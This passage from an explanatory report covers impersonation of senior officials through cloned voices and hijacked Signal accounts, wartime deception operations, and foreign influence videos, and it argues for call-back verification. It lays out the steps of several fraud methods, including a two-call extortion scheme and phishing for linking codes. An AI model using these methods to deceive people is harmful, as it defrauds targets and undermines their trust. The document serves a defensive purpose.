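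Burnham said the exchange had "zero consequence" (Nerozzi, 2026, *Burnham*). That may be true, but he is not a neutral judge, and nobody has published the messages. An impostor could learn even from a dull exchange that the number works and that the prime minister answers it himself. The case also shows that an impostor can get a head of government to reply without imitating a voice.

### The pattern in the FBI's warnings

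In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior American officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials. By December the bureau had traced the activity back to 2023. Its *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes a typical approach.

The impostor opens with a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. There he may ask about trade negotiations, offer a meeting with the president, or mention that a company is considering the target for its board. The harmful requests come later and include copies of a passport, a bank transfer, an introduction to somebody else, and a code that links the impostor's device to the target's contact list.

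Each contact list gives attackers new targets and new people to impersonate, so one success can lead to others. The FBI has not said how many people received messages or how many complied. *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says* (Vicens, 2025) reports that the FBI did not immediately answer a question about the number of recipients when the first warning came out.

### Taking over a real account

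The largest known campaign against politicians relied on Signal messages rather than a cloned voice. In early 2026, a profile called "Signal Support" told German politicians, officials and journalists that their accounts were at risk and asked for a code and PIN. In *Signal Phishing Attack*, Bernhard (2026) found digital traces that pointed to Russia. In a variant, victims scanned a QR code that linked their accounts to the hackers' device, which let the hackers read past and new chats. The hackers compromised about 300 accounts belonging to people in politics, according to a Der Spiegel report cited by WTOP News in *Germany suspects Russia is behind Signal phishing that targeted top officials* (2026).

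Bernhard (2026), in *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche*, reports that the victims included Julia Klöckner, the president of the Bundestag. Two serving ministers were reportedly among them too. We can't work out a success rate from these reports. Reuter (2026), in *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen*, reports that nearly 14,000 accounts had received the messages by January, but that figure is not limited to politicians, and the messages continued after then.

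A hijacked account is in some ways more useful to an impersonator than a cloned voice, because the messages come from the right account and appear below years of real conversation, and the hackers can study how the owner writes. In October 2026, hackers used an account belonging to Germany's governing CDU party to send Chancellor Friedrich Merz a malicious link, according to Москва 24's *DPA* (2026), which cites the German news agency dpa.

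Another campaign that autumn targeted journalists, lawyers and a member of the French parliament. Hock (2026), in *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger*, describes messages sent in the names of people the targets knew. One French lawyer thought his message came from a good friend with whom he often discussed politics. In Germany, someone posing as a journalist invited colleagues to join a discussion about Europe's negotiators on Ukraine. The invitation included a link that looked like a video meeting but would have given the hackers access to their Telegram accounts. It is unclear whether anyone fell for it.

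### A Mexican extortion case

The strongest public allegation that cloned voices were used successfully against officials comes from Mexico. In October 2026, authorities announced the arrest of a former Michoacán state treasurer, his wife, two of his children and a bodyguard. A judge ordered the five to stand trial for extortion and held them in custody. None had been convicted when the case became public.

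The alleged method involved two calls. Someone posing as a senior official's private secretary asked for the target's personal number so the official could call. The supposed official then called, cited orders from superiors, and asked for money, a contract or a government job for someone. Vanguardia's *Cae ex tesorero de Fausto Vallejo por extorsión con IA* reports that the group posed as Supreme Court justices, governors, mayors and presidential staff, and that police seized 19 mobile devices.

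Reports disagree about who the victims were. Arab News' *Mexico busts network that used AI to clone VIP voices* opens by saying the group extorted judges and governors, but later quotes the security ministry as saying the group impersonated them. La Razón's *Extesorero estatal arma red para clonar voces de góbers, alcaldes* (2026) says the victims included politicians and business people. It also says the suspects used the first conversation to learn about a target's schedule and finances, which made later calls more believable.

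The authorities say the scheme had run since at least 2021 and brought in "substantial amounts of money". Voice cloning was less convincing and harder to use in 2021, so the group may have begun without it and added it later to a fraud that already worked. A former treasurer would also have known how officials talk and which requests sound normal. The public reports don't show how much he gained from that knowledge rather than from the voices.

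### Hoaxers who reached the top without AI

Two Russian pranksters, Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, had shown long before this that a good cover story can get a caller through to senior officials. They work as "Vovan and Lexus" and publish recordings of their calls. In 2018 they reached Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, by posing as Armenia's prime minister. In 2023 they published conversations in which Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, each thought they were talking to Ukraine's president.

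The same year, they reached Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, by posing as the head of the African Union's commission. She told them that there was "a lot of fatigue" over the war in Ukraine. Her diplomatic office believed the request and put the call through, and her diplomatic adviser resigned after the recording came out. Meloni probably believed the call was genuine partly because it came through her own staff. The Mexican group allegedly relied on a similar assumption, since a person who has already spoken to the secretary expects the boss to be real.

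In 2024, David Cameron, then foreign secretary, held a video call with a man he took for Petro Poroshenko, a former president of Ukraine. Cameron became suspicious afterwards, when the man asked for other people's contact details (The Irish Times, *Embarrassing breach as Burnham exchanges texts*, 2026).

People have sometimes blamed AI for such hoaxes too quickly. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna held separate video calls with an impostor posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, grew suspicious when the impostor talked about Ukrainian refugees cheating the benefits system and about sending young men home to fight. Vienna's mayor finished his call without noticing the deception. Berlin's government described the caller as a deepfake, but the German television programme Kontraste matched the images to a real interview with Klitschko,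 which suggested the hoaxers had re-edited existing footage. Vovan and Lexus claimed responsibility.

A year earlier, several European politicians had met someone impersonating Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and press reports had also called that a deepfake. The pranksters said they had used make-up and careful lighting. They are not reliable sources, but politicians also have a reason to prefer the deepfake explanation, since being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing than being fooled by make-up.

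The case of Senator Ben Cardin is harder to classify. In September 2024 Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller asked leading questions about the coming American election and pressed Cardin to say whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the real Kuleba had not been on it. The Senate's security staff warned other offices about the caller's technical sophistication. Unlike the recorded prime minister in the Singapore fraud, this impostor held a live conversation, so the call may be the best example of a deepfake working in real time against a senior politician. But no technical analysis is public, and the Klitschko calls are a reason to be careful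 about calling it a deepfake.

### What the voice added

| Case | Channel | Claimed identity | Request | Evidence of AI | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubio, 2025 | Signal, texts, voicemail | US Secretary of State | To talk on Signal; the rest is secret | US government says the voice was AI | Unsuccessful, says an unnamed official |
| Wiles, 2025 | Texts and phone calls | White House chief of staff | Cash, a list of possible pardons | Suspected in press reports | Some believed it at first; no payment reported |
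| Burnham, 2026 | Text messages | White House chief of staff | Not public | None reported | He replied, then reported it |
| Cardin, 2024 | Video call | Former Ukrainian foreign minister | His views on missiles and the election | Reported, no public analysis | He ended the call |
| Klitschko, 2022 | Video calls | Mayor of Kyiv | Conversation about refugees | Reported, later doubted | At least one mayor noticed nothing |
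| Meloni, 2023 | Phone call | Head of the African Union's commission | Conversation about Ukraine and Africa | None reported | Pranksters published her remarks |
| German politicians, 2026 | Signal messages | Signal's support staff | A PIN, a code or a QR scan | None reported | About 300 accounts reportedly lost |
| Mexico, 2021–2026 | Phone calls, WhatsApp | Judges, governors, presidential staff | Money, contracts, jobs | Alleged by the authorities | Large payments alleged; five people charged |

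None of these is a confirmed case in which a cloned voice got a serving official to hand over money, secrets or access. The clearest successes, against Meloni and the German politicians, apparently involved no cloning.

A cloned voice probably adds little when the target has never spoken to the person being impersonated. Meloni may not have been sure how the head of the African Union's commission sounded on the phone, so a confident stranger was enough. A clone should add more when the target knows the voice, as many of Wiles's contacts did. A deputy minister would be unlikely to accept a stranger as the finance minister she speaks to every week, but a clone makes that impersonation possible for someone who can't do impressions. Cloning also lets one person pose as many officials, while a human mimic might manage two or three.

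Where we know what made a target suspicious, it was usually the request or the wording: the cash transfer, the missiles, the refugees, the contact details. A more convincing voice would not have fixed those problems, but a language model might have, by correcting the grammar and imitating Wiles's usual tone. These are also only the cases that somebody noticed, and an impostor who asked for something ordinary in the right voice may have gone unnoticed.

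### Why successes stay secret

Governments rarely discuss these incidents. Burnham's office said its policy was not to comment on "national security matters", according to the Los Angeles Times' *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026). A spokesperson for one of the German ministers said much the same about security incidents, "possible or real", according to RTVI's *Под подозрением Москва*. Governments have good reason to stay silent, because publishing what an impostor asked for would show him and others what the government had learned and which approach nearly worked.

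Victims have their own reasons not to report the impersonation. An official who gave a stranger a secret may lose her job and will look foolish. She may also not know she was deceived, particularly if the impostor only asked a few questions about a trade negotiation and then stopped writing.

The attackers' aims also bias the public record. Vovan and Lexus publish their successes because they want an audience, whereas a spy who got useful information from a foreign minister would keep quiet in order to try again. The record therefore contains many pranks, some failures that governments chose to announce, and probably very few of the most harmful successes. The absence of a confirmed success is weak evidence that cloned voices don't work on officials.

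### Why a call-back check defeats a perfect clone

The FBI advises people to find a number for the supposed sender independently and call it. This works however good the clone is, because it does not test the voice. An impostor chooses the number he calls from, but the target chooses the number she calls back. We can see the difference with Bayes' rule written in terms of odds:

odds genuine after a check = odds before × P(passes if genuine) / P(passes if fake)

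Suppose that nine in ten urgent requests from unknown numbers are genuine, so the odds that any one of them is genuine are 9 to 1. A deputy minister receives such a request from a caller who sounds exactly like the finance minister. A fake caller with a perfect voice clone would sound the same, so recognizing the voice leaves the odds at 9 to 1. She then rings the finance minister on the number in her department's directory. Suppose the real minister always confirms a genuine request, and an impostor could intercept only one such call in 100. A confirmation is then 100 times as likely if the request is genuine as if it is fake, so receiving one raises the odds to 900 to 1.

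An official's check on a request fails if the impostor controls the channel she uses for it. Replying to a hijacked Signal account, for example, only reaches the hijacker. She needs a different channel from the one that carried the request, and contact details that didn't come from the message itself. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre covers both points in *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025), which recommends "alternate, previously confirmed channels".

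Asking the caller about something private is faster and can also work. In 2024 a Ferrari executive stopped a caller with a cloned voice by asking him about a book, according to IT Pro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. But a question about a past conversation is useless if the impostor has read it, and the hackers in the German campaign could read their victims' old chats. An agreed code word that nobody has ever typed would be safer.

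### What a signed phone number proves

Phone companies can already authenticate numbers. In the American system, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to a call, and the recipient's company checks it. At the highest of three levels, the signature means the caller's company knows its customer and the customer has the right to use the number.

Call signing makes it harder for an impostor to display the finance minister's number. It doesn't stop an impostor from calling from his own number, because the signature on that call is valid. It also doesn't identify who is holding the phone. If someone steals the minister's phone and speaks through voice-conversion software, the number, the signature and the voice will all appear to be the minister's.

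An account on a messaging app is even weaker proof of identity. A Signal user can choose any display name, and the Rubio impersonator chose one that looked like a government email address. The address did not work, according to ASIS International, citing NBC News. Signal's encryption stops outsiders from reading messages in transit, but it does not stop a hacker who has linked his device to someone's account. Some apps also hide the phone number behind an account. A Philippine cybercrime agency complained in February 2026 that this kept it from quickly tracing people who had staged fake conversations with officials, which could then serve as "evidence" of corruption (The Filipino Times' *CICC warns public vs. “spoofing” scams used to frame officials* (2026)).

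### Why people skip the check

Calling back to verify a caller takes two minutes, but it can strain an aide's relations with her superiors. Most callers who claim to be from the finance minister's office are telling the truth, so if she skips the check, no harm will usually follow. If she checks every caller, she will annoy many real superiors before she catches an impostor, and they will remember it.

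Rank makes a caller's identity harder to check because asking a superior to prove who he is can sound like an accusation. Urgency adds pressure because the caller wants the file before noon, and an official who stops to check would be responsible for the delay. Secrecy keeps her from consulting colleagues who might tell her to check anyway, as the non-disclosure agreement did in the Singapore fraud. A real minister can have honest reasons for invoking rank, urgency and secrecy, so the official can't treat them as proof of fraud.

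The most senior people may also have nobody to verify who is contacting them. Axios notes reports that President Trump answers his personal phone no matter who calls. РБК-Україна's *В Німеччині хакери зламали Signal сотень посадовців* cites the Süddeutsche Zeitung as reporting that officials in Germany often used messaging apps on private devices instead of secure government channels because it was convenient.

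There seem to be no published figures on how often officials follow call-back rules. Surveys mostly count attacks. For example, *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports a finding by the research company Gartner that 41% of chief information security officers had faced deepfake attacks in the past year, but this figure doesn't measure how their staff responded.

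The best experimental evidence comes from a 1966 hospital study, in which the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had an unknown "doctor" phone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules barred nurses from accepting such an order by phone, yet 21 of them set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses, nearly all said they would have refused. People's promises to follow a rule are therefore poor evidence that they will follow it when someone of higher rank phones and tells them to break it.

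In a later experiment, published in 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson used a drug that nurses knew well and let them talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. An aide who understands the request and can ask the person at the next desk may be similarly hard to fool. A ministry could also remove the awkwardness of checking by having the finance minister tell staff that he expects them to call him back about any request to release files or move money. An aide who called him would then be following his orders, and a caller who objected to the check would give her a reason to be suspicious.

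## Historical cases of leaders deceived by adversaries

A call-back check works because the person at the other end is on the same side. Leaders who depend on spies, intercepted letters and aerial photographs usually have nobody to call. In May 1943, German officers copied a letter from one British general to another, which British intelligence had planted for them to find. They could not call the sender to ask whether he had meant it.

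### Letters on a dead man

According to the University of Plymouth's account of Operation Mincemeat, the Allies had almost won in Tunisia, and their obvious next target was Sicily. The operation was meant to convince the German high command that the Allies would attack Greece instead, with a smaller landing in Sardinia. The Twenty Committee, which ran Britain's double agents, at first rejected the idea of using a corpse, according to the National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies*. Its chairman still assigned two officers, Ewen Montagu and Charles Cholmondeley, to develop it.

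British intelligence officers took the body of a homeless Welshman from a London mortuary and dressed it as a Royal Marines major. All That's Interesting's *Operation Mincemeat* lists what they put in his pockets, including theatre ticket stubs, a receipt for an engagement ring and a bank's demand about his overdraft. A submarine crew left the body off the coast of Spain, where officials were likely to show his papers to the Germans. The main letter pointed to Greece and Sardinia as the Allies' targets and said that the Allies would pretend to threaten Sicily. If the Germans noticed real preparations against Sicily, they might then mistake them for part of the pretence.

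When Spain returned the letters, the British examined them under a microscope and found that someone had opened and resealed them. That proved only that the Germans had read them. Decoded German messages were better evidence that the deception had worked, since they showed forces moving to defend Sardinia, Corsica and Greece (Damn Interesting's *Mincemeat and the Imaginary Man*). Andrews notes that some of the troops sent to Greece came from France.

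The letters were probably not the only reason Germany sent troops to the Balkans. Hitler already feared an attack on the region, which supplied Germany with oil and metals. Mincemeat was also part of a larger deception that included an imaginary British army in Egypt, and Germany was responding to partisan attacks and doubts about its Italian ally as well. Germany still had two divisions in Sicily when the Allies landed in July, and the fighting there lasted more than five weeks.

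### An army that did not exist

In 1944 the Allies ran Operation Fortitude to protect the Normandy landings by persuading the Germans that the main invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The German command already expected an invasion there, so the harder task was to maintain that belief once Allied troops were ashore in Normandy. The Allies therefore invented an army group in south-east England under General George Patton, which would supposedly cross to the Pas-de-Calais after the Normandy landings had drawn the German reserves away.

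The Allies used fake radio traffic, dummy landing craft and double agents to deceive the German command. The most important agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, who had spent years earning the Germans' trust. He and his British case officer had made up 27 sub-agents, whose reports could appear to confirm one another. The British controlled practically every German spy in Britain, and few German aircraft got through to take photographs, so the German command had little independent information to compare with Garbo's.

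The Allies again read the enemy's messages to see whether the plan was working. They could also read the Japanese ambassador's reports from Berlin. In late May Hitler told the ambassador that he expected diversionary landings in several places, including Normandy, before the main attack across the Strait of Dover.

On 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo warned the Germans that Normandy was a diversion. His message reached Hitler's headquarters, and the Germans halted armoured reserves that had been heading for Normandy. They also kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Other reports contained the same warning, so historians can't be sure that Garbo's caused the halt. But Fortitude as a whole seems to have done more than confirm the Germans' existing belief that the main attack would come at Calais. That belief would probably have weakened as more Allied divisions appeared in Normandy,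 and the imaginary army gave the Germans a reason to keep it.

### Stalin's warnings

Stalin contributed much more to his own deception. By June 1941 Germany had about three million soldiers near the Soviet border, too many to hide, so German officials spread false explanations for their presence. They first claimed that the troops were preparing to invade Britain and were stationed in the east to stay out of range of British bombers. Later they spread rumours that Hitler would make demands before he attacked, which implied that Stalin would have time to negotiate.

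The Germans spread the stories through diplomats, the press and Orests Bērlings, a Latvian journalist in Berlin who Soviet intelligence believed was its own agent. They could judge from Soviet behaviour whether the stories were working. On 14 June the Soviet news agency TASS denied that war was coming, and Soviet trains kept delivering grain and oil to Germany until the night of the invasion.

Stalin also received dozens of accurate warnings of the German attack, including some from his spy in Tokyo, Richard Sorge, and one from Winston Churchill. He thought that Hitler would not start a second war before beating Britain, and that Britain wanted to drag the Soviet Union into the fighting, so he saw a British warning as evidence of a British plot. When a source in the German air ministry reported on 17 June that the attack was ready, Stalin dismissed the report with an obscene note.

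Stalin's head of military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, reinforced his doubts about a German attack. In March 1941 Golikov passed on reports that one was coming but concluded that they were probably disinformation. Stalin had dismissed Golikov's predecessor and had many other intelligence officers shot, so Golikov had good reason to agree with him. When Germany attacked on 22 June, many Soviet units were not on full alert, and the air force lost well over a thousand aircraft on the first day.

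The historian Barton Whaley argued in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) that the German deception mattered because it gave Stalin a consistent wrong explanation for everything he saw. The rumoured ultimatum is the best support for that view, since it let Stalin accept that the troops were real and still expect a warning. But Stalin already believed that Hitler would avoid a two-front war before he heard the rumours, and he might well have rejected the warnings without them.

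### One source with a hundred reports

The false belief that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came mainly from one man, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany codenamed Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about 100 reports from him. The Americans could not question him freely, and the agency did not try to verify who he was or what he knew.

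In 2005, a US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb investigated the failure. It found that the American intelligence estimate of October 2002 had attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. But besides Curveball, analysts still trusted only two of them, and each had provided a single report. The estimate also called Curveball "credible". The word apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but readers could easily have thought that someone had vetted him.

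There were plenty of warnings about Curveball. An American who met him in 2000 was concerned about his apparent hangover. In 2001 satellite images showed a wall across the path he said mobile laboratories used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In autumn 2002 a representative of the German service privately told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. One of the division's officers repeated the concerns at a meeting in December, but the CIA's weapons analyst defended him, and her view prevailed.

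In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had such laboratories. According to the National Security Archive, his claim about Iraq's biological weapons rested mainly on Curveball. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that a CIA officer described phoning the agency's director, George Tenet, around midnight before the speech to warn him. Tenet told the commission that he did not recall such a warning.

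Curveball was not part of an enemy operation. He told the Guardian in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. Some people had suspected the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown, of directing him, but The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns* quotes the commission as saying that CIA investigators found no evidence that any organisation did. He also had no equivalent of Britain's decoded messages, though his questioners' interest may have shown him which stories they wanted to hear.

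Curveball's lies clearly affected American intelligence. Before 2002, agencies had said that Iraq could have biological weapons, and that year they said that it did. It is much less certain how far the lies affected the decision to invade, because the Bush administration already wanted Saddam removed and its claims about nuclear and chemical weapons relied on other evidence. Analysts were also ready to believe Curveball. They had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 war, and when inspectors found nothing, the analysts concluded that Iraq was good at hiding things.

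### Why it is easier to reinforce a belief

American writers on deception call this pattern Magruder's principle, which holds that it is generally easier to strengthen a belief an opponent already holds than to give him a new one. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 marched the same soldiers past Union observers again and again. His opponent, George McClellan, was already inclined to think himself outnumbered and delayed his attack. *Deception Maxims*, a study for the CIA from around 1980, drew on historical cases that Whaley had collected and made the principle its first maxim. In 1981 Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, gave a psychological explanation, arguing that people tend to fit new evidence into what they already think.

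Bayes' rule shows that the principle would hold even for someone with no such bias. The evidence needed to reach a given level of confidence is:

strength of evidence = odds needed / odds at the start

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Suppose a commander will move his troops once he is 90% sure of a landing in Greece, which is odds of 9 to 1. If he starts at 80%, or 4 to 1, the deceiver needs evidence with a strength of 9/4, or 2.25. If he starts at 10%, or 1 to 9, the deceiver needs evidence with a strength of 81, which is 36 times as strong.

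The historical evidence that it is easier to reinforce a target's beliefs than to create new ones is less clear than the arithmetic. Deceivers were not randomly assigned to one approach or the other, and a deceiver who knows what his enemy believes probably has good intelligence, which would help any plan. Famous cases also tend to be successful ones. A less successful case came in 1943, when the Allies faked preparations to invade France to keep German troops there, but the Germans continued moving divisions elsewhere. Still, War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, repeats the principle as advice for planners today.

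The experiments in which AI won over nearly half of a policy's opponents do not necessarily contradict this, because many of those people had thought little about the policies and nobody was helping them find evidence on the other side. A commander's estimate of where an enemy will land is usually based on more thought and evidence.

### Campaigns aimed at the public

Operation Mincemeat needed to deceive only a few people, whereas a campaign aimed at voters has to reach millions, most of whom pay little attention. The best-known modern example of such a campaign was run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 US presidential election.

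Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tested whether its posts were linked to changes in what people thought. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again before the election, and later asked how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's own list to identify the Russian ones. They then estimated:

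change in opinion = a + b × log(Russian posts + 1)

If b is close to zero, people with many Russian posts in their feeds changed their opinions in about the same way as people with few. Comparing each person's later answers with their earlier ones removes the effect of fixed traits such as upbringing.

The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure to the posts and people's opinions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. Their central estimate was that the posts changed Donald Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The distribution of the posts helps explain this. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign,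 people had an average of 4 Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

The result does not prove that the campaign had no effect. Eady and colleagues could rule out links larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of their 18 opinion measures. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points on the 0–100 scale, that limit would be 5 points, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Trump won Michigan by about 0.2 percentage points, well inside the interval for voting, although he would have won the election without that state. People also chose whom to follow, so the study can't establish cause and effect. It covered posts that appeared in people's feeds, whether or not they read them, and it excluded other platforms and the hacking of Democrats' emails.

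### Fake videos before the 2026 midterms

The newest Russian campaigns rely more on video. Researchers attribute many of these videos to an operation they call Storm-1516. Some of its 2024 videos used actors, including one in which a man claimed to be a Haitian immigrant voting more than once in Georgia. Three US agencies said the next day that Russian influence actors had made that video (KIOS's *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions* (2024)).

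On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, a month-old account on X posted videos with a baseless accusation against James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Fifteen apparent bots shared the post immediately, and three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos about 12 hours later. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that the video received an estimated 857,000 views within 24 hours.

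Another video imitated a newscast and attributed invented claims to a former intern of Sherrod Brown, a Democratic candidate in Ohio. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes, told the Associated Press that AI had probably generated or altered both the Brown and Talarico videos, but called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake" (MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026)). The link to Storm-1516 is based on the videos' style and on accounts that had shared its earlier work.

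The number of views doesn't show how many people watched. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes a separate Russian network, Matryoshka, that inflates its view counts. Some of its clips gained up to 200,000 views in an hour and then no more, with almost no likes. One of the posts about Talarico passed 1.3 million views, but no published research shows how many came from Texas voters or whether the videos changed anyone's vote.

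Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who tracks the operation, doubts that it converts many people. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR, but he thinks propagandists can reinforce beliefs. Lisa Kaplan, whose company Alethea also tracks it, thinks such videos are mainly meant to stir up anger or fear and so affect who turns out to vote. Researchers could test for both effects with a study like the one from 2016, but only if they had surveyed voters before the videos appeared.

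### How a mass campaign reaches a leader

A politician may respond to a fake video without ever seeing it. Her press officer may ask how to answer it, a journalist may question her about it, or angry letters may convince her that her voters believe it. Accounts that spread the Talarico videos also posted them in replies to politicians and journalists, which suggests that someone wanted those people to notice.

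An earlier false story reached the US Senate. In November 2023 a fake American news site, which researchers have linked to Storm-1516, claimed that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts with American aid. The following month, after Zelensky met privately with senators, Senator Thom Tillis, who supported the aid, said that corruption had come up because some people were saying the money would be spent on yachts. The BBC reported his remarks when it traced the story's spread.

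The claim therefore took up time in a meeting between a president and the people deciding whether to fund his army. It probably did not change the outcome by itself. Many opponents of the aid already thought Ukraine was corrupt or wanted the money spent at home, and Congress approved a large package in April 2024.

A campaign can also affect a leader through its reputation. Eady and colleagues suggest that the 2016 operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to doubt the election. A government that overestimates such a campaign may help it in the same way.

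### What AI would change

AI would reduce some of the work in these operations. A language model could draft the dead major's letters, his bank's complaint and his fiancée's notes in minutes, but the plan would still need a body, a submarine and Spanish officials willing to show the papers to the Germans. Getting false material to a leader through a channel he trusts would still take people, access or a successful hack.

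AI can already create far more false identities than Garbo did. The dating-app studio that used Claude had more than 4,700 personas, compared with Garbo's 27 sub-agents. But Garbo had an advantage because the Germans had so few other sources. To deceive a modern leader in the same way, an operator would have to control or imitate several sources that her staff consider independent, and nobody has publicly shown that AI can do this.

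AI might help deceivers most by giving them faster feedback, though this too is conjecture. British planners waited weeks to learn from decoded messages whether Operation Mincemeat had worked. A chatbot can adjust its argument after every reply, but it receives only what the target chooses to tell it. An attacker who had also hijacked the messaging accounts of the target's aides could read what they thought of the story and have an AI revise it the same day. No one is publicly known to have done all of this to a national leader.

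The same tools could help the people being deceived. Software could have shown that about 100 of the 102 reports behind the 2002 claim about mobile laboratories came from one man. But the analysts who made the claim already knew how much they relied on him, so the software would have helped only if its warning had reached the officials who read their estimate.
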